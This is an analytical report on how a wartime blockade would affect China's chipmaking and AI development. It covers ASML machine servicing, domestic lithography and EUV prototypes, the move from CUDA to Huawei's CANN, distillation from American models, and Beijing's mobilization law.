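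ASML says it meets over 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, from stocks near its customers (ASML's *Customer support*). Chinese factories have therefore had little need for large stocks of their own, although the threat of sanctions has given them a reason to start building them. Beijing could seize any ASML parts in mainland warehouses. Many of ASML's service engineers in China are presumably Chinese and would stay, but they would lose access to colleagues and software in the Netherlands.

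So far, governments have only partly restricted this service. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink said the company could not use American parts on a limited number of Chinese machines but could service everything else (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). Dutch officials reportedly planned to let some service licences lapse at the end of 2024 (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). ASML may still do basic maintenance, but not upgrades that substantially improve a machine's performance (Tom's Hardware, *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*).

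The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would originally have banned servicing any immersion machine in China. A House committee narrowed it, and neither chamber had passed it by mid-October, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, but it would be much less likely to protect this trade during a war between China and the United States, the Netherlands' main ally.

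IO+ reports that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but it gives no source for the figure. Lithography machines can last for decades with proper care. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* reports that about 95% of the company's PAS 5500 series, which dates from the 1990s, was still in use. But those machines have had a steady supply of parts, and they print much coarser patterns.

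Remote disabling is a smaller danger. Bloomberg reported that ASML, in a discussion with the Dutch government about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, said it could disable its EUV machines remotely (Evertiq's *ASML*). China has no ASML EUV machines, and there are no reports that the company can do the same to its DUV machines there. A factory could also disconnect its machines from outside networks. Expired software licences or missing service passwords might cause more trouble, because technicians could need a valid licence or password after replacing a part.

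Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts to improve older ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). But TrendForce doubts that outside repairers could fully replace the original makers' precision parts, software and process settings (*USMCA enters annual review*). An unconfirmed report that Chinese engineers damaged a DUV machine while trying to copy it and had to call ASML for help supports this doubt (TrendForce, *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help*, 2025).

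The easiest source of parts would be other machines. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. In a war they could take those machines apart to repair the ones in use. This works well for pumps and stages, but poorly for laser chambers once most of them are worn out. Beijing RSLaser makes lasers of the same type, though engineers would have to adapt its parts to a foreign design.

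Nearly all the machines would probably still work after 90 days. After a year, perhaps a quarter would be broken, stripped for parts or too inaccurate for the finest layers, rising to between half and three-quarters after three years. These are guesses, since no country has lost ASML's support on this scale. In the worst case, SMIC would keep about 11 of the 44 machines its advanced lines need. If poor overlay had also doubled the density of defects, yield on the Ascend 950's dies would fall from about 35% to 12%, and making Huawei's chips would take nine or ten machines. SMIC could just make enough for Huawei, but it would make few chips for anyone else.

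CXMT would have more machines to spare. On the same assumptions, its planned output of 350,000 wafers a month needs about 160 machines, so a quarter of them could print almost three times its 2026 HBM output. Most of the lost output would be ordinary memory for phones and computers.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

A factory also stops if it cannot etch patterns, deposit films or find defects. Chinese toolmakers are stronger in these steps than in lithography. Tom's Hardware's survey of their roadmaps cites industry figures for 2025 that put domestic machines at over 40% of purchases in both etching and thin-film deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography. Naura, a Beijing company, became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment that year. These shares cover all Chinese factories, including many that make older chips, so they overstate how well SMIC's advanced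 lines could manage with Chinese tools.

Measurement tools are probably the weakest of these. Engineers use them to correct overlay, so losing them would make multipatterning harder even if every lithography machine still worked. In March 2026, the heads of YMTC and Naura, together with a co-founder of SMIC, described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

China has already lost some foreign support for these tools. In October 2022 American rules stopped US engineers from supporting advanced Chinese chip production, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC. YMTC kept producing, and less than a year later Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. This suggests that a factory can keep running after foreign engineers suddenly leave. But ASML continued to service its machines, and the factories could still buy many parts through intermediaries.

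### The immersion machine that SMIC is testing

SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has worked on lithography since 2002. Its most advanced product, the SSA600, prints 90-nanometre features without immersion. Tom's Hardware reported that it was in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* finds negligible sales. SMEE also announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has put it to use. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a much cruder machine, with an overlay error of 15 nanometres, compared with 2.5 nanometres for ASML's flagship immersion machines.

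Yuliangsheng, a newer company affiliated with the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, has moved faster. It supplied the immersion machine that SMIC was reported to be testing in September 2025. The Financial Times compared the machine's design to that of ASML's NXT:1950i, which went on sale around 2008. SMIC was more likely to be making first test patterns than actual chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*, which gave 2027 as the target for putting such machines on production lines.

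In July 2026 a source told Reuters that another company, Shanghai Aishengna, had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun producing immersion machines. It reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to send the first to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that the machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. It reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning.

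Nobody has published the machine's speed or overlay. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* guesses that it prints a handful of wafers an hour, while a commercial machine needs to print about 100 and ASML's best print over 300. At high speed, bubbles form in the water and droplets stay behind on the wafer, which spoils the alignment.

Whether the machines would matter in a war depends on this unknown speed. If Aishengna delivered all 25 and they averaged five wafers an hour, they could print about 1,100 advanced wafers a month, a quarter of what the Ascend 950 needs. At an average of 50 an hour, they could print 11,000, well over twice the need. Factories could also use the new machines for less precise layers and save the ASML machines for the finest ones.

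### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Huawei coordinates the project, which employs former ASML engineers and uses parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. According to Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Beijing wants it to make one by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

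No report since then describes a working chip. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026).

The same month, the startup Langdao Silex announced an EUV light source. It says 90% of the components are Chinese and expects to commercialize the source in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes the Korean lithography specialist Ahn Jin-ho, who suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. Langdao's source produces just over 15 watts of EUV light and can run for about 100 hours, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts,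 while ASML's production machines use about 600. A weaker source needs proportionally longer for each exposure.

The optics are probably further behind than the light source. Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, takes months to make and align the mirrors for one machine. A state institute in Changchun has built a working EUV optical system, but one of Reuters' sources said it was still several steps behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency. Engineers can partly make up for weak light with longer exposures, but a badly shaped mirror blurs every exposure. The stage and control system are harder to judge until the prototype starts printing wafers. They are more likely to be the weakest parts of the immersion machine, because its optics reportedly work well enough to print and they have to keep the wafer aligned while moving it quickly.

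### When Chinese machines could matter

Epoch AI expects advanced Chinese lithography to arrive only after 2030. AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast puts large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s and commercial EUV in the late 2030s. The forecast compares China's machines with old ASML models and assumes China will progress as fast as ASML did. The Yuliangsheng prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to sell a machine suited to 7 nanometres, and TSMC began commercial production at that level three years later. At the same pace, China would reach that level between 2033 and 2036.

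Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic, predicting in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. However, Jo reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

Chinese engineers have several advantages that ASML lacked. They know which approaches worked, so they can skip experiments such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light from xenon. They can also study ASML's machines and recruit its former staff, and the state will fund the work even if it makes no commercial sense. These advantages should shorten the design work. They help less with joint testing, through which ASML and TSMC spent years finding out why particular wafers failed. SMIC is also a less experienced partner than TSMC was.

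Aishengna's production plans are consistent with the slower forecast. ASML began shipping the NXT:1950i two years after the models that AI Futures Project compares to China's 2025 prototype, so 20 similar machines in 2027 would put China on ASML's schedule. But the forecast is for machines that a chipmaker could use profitably on a large scale. A wartime government could accept slow machines and poor yields, because Huawei's accelerators need few wafers. Some useful production on Chinese immersion machines is therefore plausible between 2028 and 2030, provided the parts remain available.

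Many critical components of Aishengna's machine come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited output to about five machines this year, Tom's Hardware reports. If a war began in 2027, most of the 20 machines planned for that year would probably not be built. Engineers would have to finish machines with salvaged parts, which chip factories would also want for repairing their ASML machines.

War would help Chinese toolmakers in one respect, because chipmakers cut off from ASML would have to use domestic lithography machines. Chipmakers have avoided these because ASML's machines give them better yields and higher speeds. In 2023 one Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had ever dared to run a domestic machine in its factory. In a war, toolmakers could finally test their machines on large numbers of wafers. A blockade would probably delay Chinese immersion machines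 for the first year or two, then speed up their improvement if Chinese suppliers could replace the Japanese parts.

EUV would benefit much less. The Shenzhen prototype depends even more on salvaged foreign parts, and Beijing might move its best engineers to repairing DUV machines. ASML took ten years to get from its first full EUV prototype in 2010 to 5-nanometre production at TSMC in 2020. Even if the Shenzhen prototype printed its first working chip in 2028, it would contribute almost nothing to a three-year war that began in 2027.

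## Foreign software, research and model outputs

Under a blockade, Chinese companies would still have the software stored on their own disks, but war would cut them off from updates, foreign engineers and the outputs of American AI models. As their Nvidia chips wore out, Chinese laboratories would also have to move more of their work to Huawei chips, which use different software.

### From model code down to the chip

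Researchers usually write a model in Python with PyTorch, a free library that began at Facebook. PyTorch breaks the model's calculations into standard operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The accelerator carries out each operation by running a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. Nvidia's CUDA software includes kernels for its chips and a compiler for programmers who write their own. A driver passes the kernels to the hardware, usually on a computer running Linux, a free operating system.

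Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN in place of CUDA. A PyTorch add-on maps each standard operation to a CANN kernel, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a study of running models on Ascend chips. Researchers can therefore keep much of their PyTorch code.

| Layer | What China already has | What a war could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | The laboratories' own work | Nothing |
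| PyTorch | Full copies; Huawei's alternative, MindSpore | A say in future versions |
| Kernels and compilers | DeepSeek's own kernels; installed Nvidia tools | New Nvidia libraries |
| CUDA or CANN | Installed CUDA; CANN, which Huawei controls | New CUDA versions and Nvidia's help |
| Drivers | Installed copies; Huawei's own | Nvidia's fixes for faults and security holes |
| Operating system | Full copies of Linux; Chinese versions of it | A say in future versions |

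Installed CUDA would keep working because it does not need Nvidia's permission each time it runs. Ordinary training does not need a licence server, although Nvidia's software for dividing a chip between virtual machines does. Nvidia could declare a company's CUDA licence void, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce that during a war. New versions of CUDA mainly add support for new chips, which China would not get. Losing security fixes would matter more, but intermediaries in a neutral country could pass them on.

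The licences of PyTorch and Linux let anyone use, change and share the code, and new terms would not apply to versions already released. Chinese developers might still lose their roles in such projects. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, the people who approve changes, because of sanctions on Russia, but Russians could still download the system.

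Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 to comply with American sanctions, and it could do the same in China. Existing Chinese copies would survive, and a full copy normally includes the project's whole history of changes. Chinese sites such as Gitee host copies of many projects, and Alibaba's ModelScope stores downloadable models. Some small packages would probably be missing, and engineers might spend the first weeks finding them.

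DeepSeek would need less outside help than most AI labs. Its engineers replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication with their own, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its current generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most layers of a later model need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to write an answer. Having fewer kernels makes the software easier to maintain and to rewrite for another chip.

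### What a move from CUDA to CANN involves

Engineers have to rewrite a specialised Nvidia kernel, not just recompile it, to run it on Huawei's Ascend chip. The Ascend has separate units for multiplying matrices, doing simpler arithmetic and moving data, and the programmer has to keep all of them busy. Engineers must then decide how to divide the model among thousands of chips.

Engineers also have to check the arithmetic, because adding the same decimal numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and such differences can build up over weeks of training. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei engineers tested individual operations and then complete training runs for numerical accuracy.

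A project in Shenzhen shows most clearly how much work remains after a model first runs. In June 2026 the city's government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). The team's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), shows that the published software recipe used only 11.67% of the chips' rated speed for the model's own arithmetic.

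Communication between chips took up 52% of the recorded running time. About a quarter of the rest went to sparse attention, DeepSeek's method for letting a model consult only selected parts of a long text. The arithmetic units were mostly idle during this step while the chips fetched scattered pieces of data. The team divided the model differently, merged kernels and used an AI agent to help rewrite the slowest ones. Utilization rose to 34.22%, almost three times the original figure. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 on H100s, but Llama 3 has a simpler design.

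By a rough calculation, pre-training V4-Pro on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs would take 50 days at 34% utilization and nearly five months at 12%. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding attention. Each 910C is rated at about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The estimate assumes that the Shenzhen team's efficiency would hold on a cluster about eight times larger, which is optimistic.

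DeepSeek's models suit Huawei's hardware in one respect, which is that they do a lot of arithmetic for each byte sent between chips. They are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, often on different chips. Sending the data takes time, but a chip can hide this delay if it has enough arithmetic to do while the data travels. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, sending a token to an expert and back moves 3h bytes and requires 6hd operations, where h is how many numbers represent the token and d is the expert's internal width, 3,072. That is 2d, or 6,144, operations per byte.

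By that ratio, a 910C needs a link of about 130 gigabytes a second, or roughly 175 if it sends the data at higher precision. Epoch AI puts the chip's link inside a supernode at 400, above both figures. The Shenzhen measurements are consistent with this, since traffic between experts took under 8% of the running time. Most of the communication delay came from combining partial results and passing work between groups of chips.

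### Running a model and training one

Running a finished model on Chinese chips no longer looks like a serious obstacle. Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies had DeepSeek's V4 working on their products the day it was released, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950s, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Global Times is state-run, but outsiders can use the published code to test the claims about speed.

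Other companies may have a harder time. Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular free program for serving models, replaces large parts of the original but still lacks some of its features.

It is less clear whether Chinese developers can train frontier models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascends after it released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascends then failed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Huawei's engineers had more success getting the chips to run models, and that critics blamed the training problems on unstable chips, slow links between chips and weak software.

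Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 conflict. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips and no Nvidia chips. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Quartz (2026) reported that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown.

DeepSeek's technical report contradicts the strongest claim. It describes how engineers adapted the backward pass to the processing units inside Nvidia chips. Only training uses this step, which calculates how to adjust a model's numbers. The report mentions Ascends as a second platform on which DeepSeek tested its method for hiding expert traffic, but the company released only the CUDA version of that code. It therefore probably did much of V4's training, and perhaps nearly all of it, on Nvidia chips.

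The Shenzhen project is also narrower than its announcement suggested. The team further trained an existing model on more text and about 10,000 worked examples in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and transport. It did not use reinforcement learning, the training on graded tasks that takes up much of post-training at frontier laboratories.

The boldest claim about pre-training comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. But *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) reports that the model's public documentation mentions only "AI ASIC superpods", without calling them Chinese. An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work, and "superpod" is a term Huawei uses. Fortune (2026) reported that the model matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases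 from about five months earlier.

Z.ai's GLM-5 is another large example. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* cites Reuters for the claim that Z.ai trained the model entirely on Ascends with MindSpore. China Telecom gives more engineering detail in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). The company has released a 29-billion-parameter model trained entirely on Ascends, which uses only 4 billion parameters at a time, a twelfth as many as V4-Pro. *TeleChat to Xing4* also describes pre-training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascends.

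Evidence from outside Huawei is limited. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator trained on accelerators from the Chinese company Sugon. Together, the accelerators were only about as fast as 80 H100s.

Outsiders can test the quality of these models, but the published files don't show which chips trained them. Huawei and its state-owned customers have an interest in reporting success. Still, several organisations now report large runs on Chinese chips, and some describe the engineering problems in detail. China can probably pre-train large models on Ascends, though less efficiently than on Nvidia chips. It is still uncertain whether it can do so at the frontier.

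DeepSeek's V5 should be a better test, since the company may train it mainly on Ascends, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). Huawei engineers now work in DeepSeek's offices, and DeepSeek intends to start training on the Ascend 950DT around the end of 2026, according to reporting by The Information cited in Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026). In September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its libraries for arithmetic and communication. The published results for these libraries cover individual components on a specially tuned system, so they don't show how a full training run would perform.

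In a war, laboratories could move to Ascend chips in stages as their Nvidia chips failed. A team new to CANN might need six months to a year before it could train a large model efficiently. This is a guess based on DeepSeek, which took more than a year to get from its R2 failure to its September software release.

### Software for designing chips

Huawei can keep making its existing Ascend chips without new design software, but it needs such software to design later generations. Engineers use it to turn a description of a chip into a layout of billions of transistors, and to check that the layout meets SMIC's manufacturing rules. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and a branch of Germany's Siemens dominate the market. Customers usually rent the software for a few years at a time, and it stops working when the licence keys expire.

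The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions about six weeks later, too soon for them to show much effect. Huawei's experience is more informative. American sanctions cut off its normal access to new versions of the software in 2019, yet it later designed the Ascend 910C and 950. It presumably relied on older copies and Chinese tools, and may have used unlicensed software.

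Huawei's Xu Zhijun said in 2023 that the company and its Chinese partners had built design tools for 14-nanometre and older chips. Empyrean, China's largest supplier of such tools, is stronger in analogue chips and display panels than in big digital processors. Software that adjusts photomasks to correct for optical distortion may be the hardest to replace, because SMIC's multipatterning leaves little room for error.

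The loss should have little effect on the Ascend 960, which uses the same manufacturing process as the 950. The 970 is more exposed because it needs a denser process. Chinese designers that still rent American tools would have trouble sooner, as their licence keys expired. They could probably bypass some licence checks, but they would get no help from the vendors when an old program mishandled a new process.

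### Ideas from abroad and at home

*DeepSeek-V4* shows how much Chinese laboratories draw on published research. The model's basic design, the transformer, comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers. The American researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, the method used to adjust the model's numbers during training, and Moonshot later adapted it to large models. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI for a refinement that lets parts of the model ignore irrelevant text.

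Chinese researchers would keep the papers and open models they have already downloaded. They could probably read most new papers too, since a paper published for American academics is hard to hide from Chinese ones. The leading American companies already keep their best methods secret, so a wartime ban on publishing would deprive Chinese researchers of less than it would have a few years ago.

DeepSeek has made important discoveries of its own. V4 compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries and, in some layers, uses only the most relevant ones. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and uses 10% as much memory for earlier text. DeepSeek also found a way to stabilise hyper-connections, a ByteDance technique for passing information between a model's layers that had often made large training runs fail.

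DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so developers don't need to train a separate model as a judge. Chinese laboratories also learn from one another, and a blockade would not interrupt that exchange. GLM-5, for example, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention.

### Answers from American models

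In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. By late April, the US government had instructed its embassies to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to Tom's Hardware.

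DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally train on data generated by OpenAI's models, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*. This statement doesn't rule out unintentional training on the many ChatGPT answers that people have posted online, and it doesn't address the allegations about Claude. Anthropic's figures rest on its own records and judgement about who controlled the accounts.

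The amount of copied text alone does not show how much copying helped, because post-training needs far less data than pre-training. If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 750 million tokens, about 0.002% of the text used to pre-train V4-Pro. But in the Shenzhen project, further pre-training and the 10,000 worked examples raised V4-Flash's average score in operations research from 60.5% to 71.8%. A small set of good answers from American models could be similarly valuable.

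The same experiment also suggests an alternative to copying American models. The team generated much of its material with AI models and checked it with mathematical software, without needing a stronger American model as a teacher. Laboratories can do this wherever a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. Copying probably helps more with writing and professional judgement, where an American model can also grade the answers.

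No independent experiment has measured the total benefit of distillation for a frontier Chinese laboratory. The projected nine-month lag without distillation implies a loss of two to three months. ChinaTalk's higher estimate probably overstates the loss in a war, because it also assumes that Chinese laboratories could no longer follow methods Americans had proved. They would still see what new American products could do, and researchers can often judge from that which ideas are worth trying.

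### Which losses would come first

Chinese users would lose access to American models in the first days, except where they could reach them through intermediaries. Engineers would lose coding assistants as well as training data. Some evidently still use American assistants, since ByteDance was restricting employees' access to Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to a report that appeared alongside TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Chinese coding models could replace them, with some loss of productivity. A training run already under way would be barely affected within 90 days, because its software and data would be in place.

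Losing access to American models' outputs would affect the next one or two Chinese model releases, during the first year. Missing CUDA updates would matter little in that year. By the third year, the lack of foreign design software could delay new Ascend chips, and laboratories would depend more on CANN as their Nvidia chips failed. CANN should be better by then, because every large Chinese laboratory would be finding its faults and Huawei would have strong reasons to fix them. If other teams start with utilization as low as the Shenzhen team's, better software could get two or three times as much training from the same Ascends, which would more than make up for the chips lost to wear.

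## How the state could mobilize AI firms

In a war, Chinese law would let Beijing take over AI companies' chips and data centres and assign their engineers to military work. Beijing could give the orders within days, but combining the chips into larger clusters would take months. The armed forces might also want many of the chips for purposes other than training frontier models.

### What the law allows

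The 2010 National Defence Mobilization Law required every citizen and organization to accept the requisition of civilian resources, according to Shine's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. A revised version took effect on 1 October 2026. It defines mobilization as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, according to the text published in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Older duties to stockpile goods and supply them to military producers now extend to data and software.

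| Article | Power or duty | Possible effect on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Organizations must answer surveys of resources useful in war | It reports its chips and where they are |
| 47 | Firms with military production tasks must store equipment, data and software, and train specialist teams | It keeps servers and staff ready for military work |
| 49 | Suppliers must serve those firms first | A weapons contractor's jobs go ahead of its own training run |
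| 63 | Officials may seize civilian resources | It loses servers or a whole data hall |
| 73 | The state may control networks and energy, and restrict movement | Officials choose which AI services stay online |

Officials can seize property only after mobilization begins, and only if stockpiles cannot meet the need in time, as 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* reports. The 2010 law provided for requisition, which usually means temporary use, and the new law adds expropriation, which usually means taking ownership. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks the addition implies broader control over civilian firms, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*.

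The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provides for fair compensation for direct economic losses, which would presumably include a wrecked server but not a year's delay in releasing a model. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines, forced compliance and in some cases criminal charges, according to Adevărul's *China își pune economia pe picior de război* (2026).

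Article 8 of China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law refers to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields" without naming AI, although Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells data on Chinese firms, claims that it explicitly covers AI. Two Chinese scholars interviewed by 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site, in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026) read it broadly. Xu Kui of the National Defence University lists AI among the emerging fields, and Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law says that mobilization now extends to scheduling computing power.

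Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that the law makes a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 an asset the state can mobilize. This adds little for K3, because anyone, including the Chinese army, can already download it. The law matters more for the chips and engineers needed to train K3's successor.

The duties in Articles 47 and 49 concern military goods, and a general-purpose language model does not obviously qualify. Beijing could classify it as a military good, or simply seize the chips it wanted. Unless it did either, the law would favour a missile designer's simulations over an AI laboratory's next model.

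### Who would give the orders

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, formally decides on mobilization, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can report to the legislature and act without waiting for its decision. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party and the military commission and is also president, so these procedures would hardly slow him down.

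A National Defence Mobilization Commission coordinates mobilization under the Party's leadership. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that approves purchases of Nvidia's H200, has set up a department to run the mobilization commission's daily business, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸大修「國防動員法」 國家發改委增設「國防動員綜合司」*. The armed forces submit requests, the mobilization commission coordinates them, and local governments issue orders to the owners.

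*中国《国防动员法》大修* (联合早报, 2026) reports that provinces, cities and counties opened their own mobilization offices in 2022 and 2023, many of them in former civil air defence offices. In December 2025 the head of Shanghai's data bureau gave the city's office a lecture on how data circulates, according to the civil defence bulletin *上海民防之声* (2026). Most of these offices probably know far more about civil defence than about AI clusters, so the NDRC and the industry ministry would have to make the important decisions about computing.

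In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that the system had long suffered from confused chains of command, too few staff and unreliable surveys of resources, though reforms had brought some progress. Unreliable surveys would be a particular problem for AI chips, because companies have reason to hide smuggled chips and underreport the rest.

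### Military-civil fusion in practice

Military-civil fusion is the policy of joining civilian and military industry, research and infrastructure. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. It includes military contracts for private firms, shared technical standards, and civilian buildings and equipment designed with military needs in mind. The government also forms militia units from specialists in fields such as AI, drones and cybersecurity.

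Contract notices are among the few public records of AI firms' work for the Chinese military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The study covers only published notices, so it misses secret work. A contract for one AI product also does not give the army access to a company's training clusters.

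Reuters (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from this year and found that universities and research institutes had bought or rented restricted Nvidia chips from Chinese suppliers. Several of these institutions had close links to China's defence industry or military research. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on an American export blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October for its management school. Its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts in January for servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning. Another of its institutes rented at least 24 older A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

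The purchases and rentals that Reuters quantifies total about 76 chips, equivalent to roughly 40 H100s, which is too few to train a frontier model. The records show that some chips get past American controls, but they are weak evidence that military-civil fusion gives military researchers easy access to civilian computing, because the university was renting chips in small batches from little-known suppliers, much as a small company would.

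Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 CNAS report that military-civil fusion was still more an ambition than an achievement. Thorne reports similar trouble with the specialist militias, whose training has suffered partly because military and business needs conflict. Even analysts who expect the policy to work in a war are relying on an assumption. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the PRC Military Fuel System* (2026) assumes it would work for fuel, but warns that incompatible equipment or reluctant civilian crews could prevent that. Reluctance may be less of a problem among AI engineers, who would be working far from the fighting.

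### Peacetime control

Beijing already influences AI companies in peacetime, for example by restricting H200 imports, so it would not need the mobilization law to do so. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

Officials also restrict some researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In a war, such restrictions would help keep scarce staff in the country, but they could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home.

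Local governments have invested in Z.ai, and state investors own smaller stakes, of 1%, in an important ByteDance subsidiary and some Alibaba units. These 1% "golden shares" provide little funding, but the ByteDance one came with a board seat. Such a seat could give officials early knowledge of a company's plans, though they would still need technical staff to judge whether a training run deserved more chips.

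The state also wants to link the country's data centres. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of those built during an earlier boom were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. The industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a network to sell their spare capacity, and aimed to connect public computing centres nationwide by 2028. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

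### Pooling the chips

If Beijing ordered Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the state telecoms companies to put their accelerators into a national pool, officials would first need a list of each cluster's chips, network, storage and current work. They could then give whole clusters to chosen laboratories. This could happen within 90 days, because the machines would stay in place and their usual operators would keep running them.

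Many of the chips would be busy serving customers. Officials could close video generators and entertainment chatbots without much harm, but cutting off the factories, banks and programmers that use the same clouds would do more damage. The idle public computing centres would be easier to take, but many are small and use whatever chips their builders could get.

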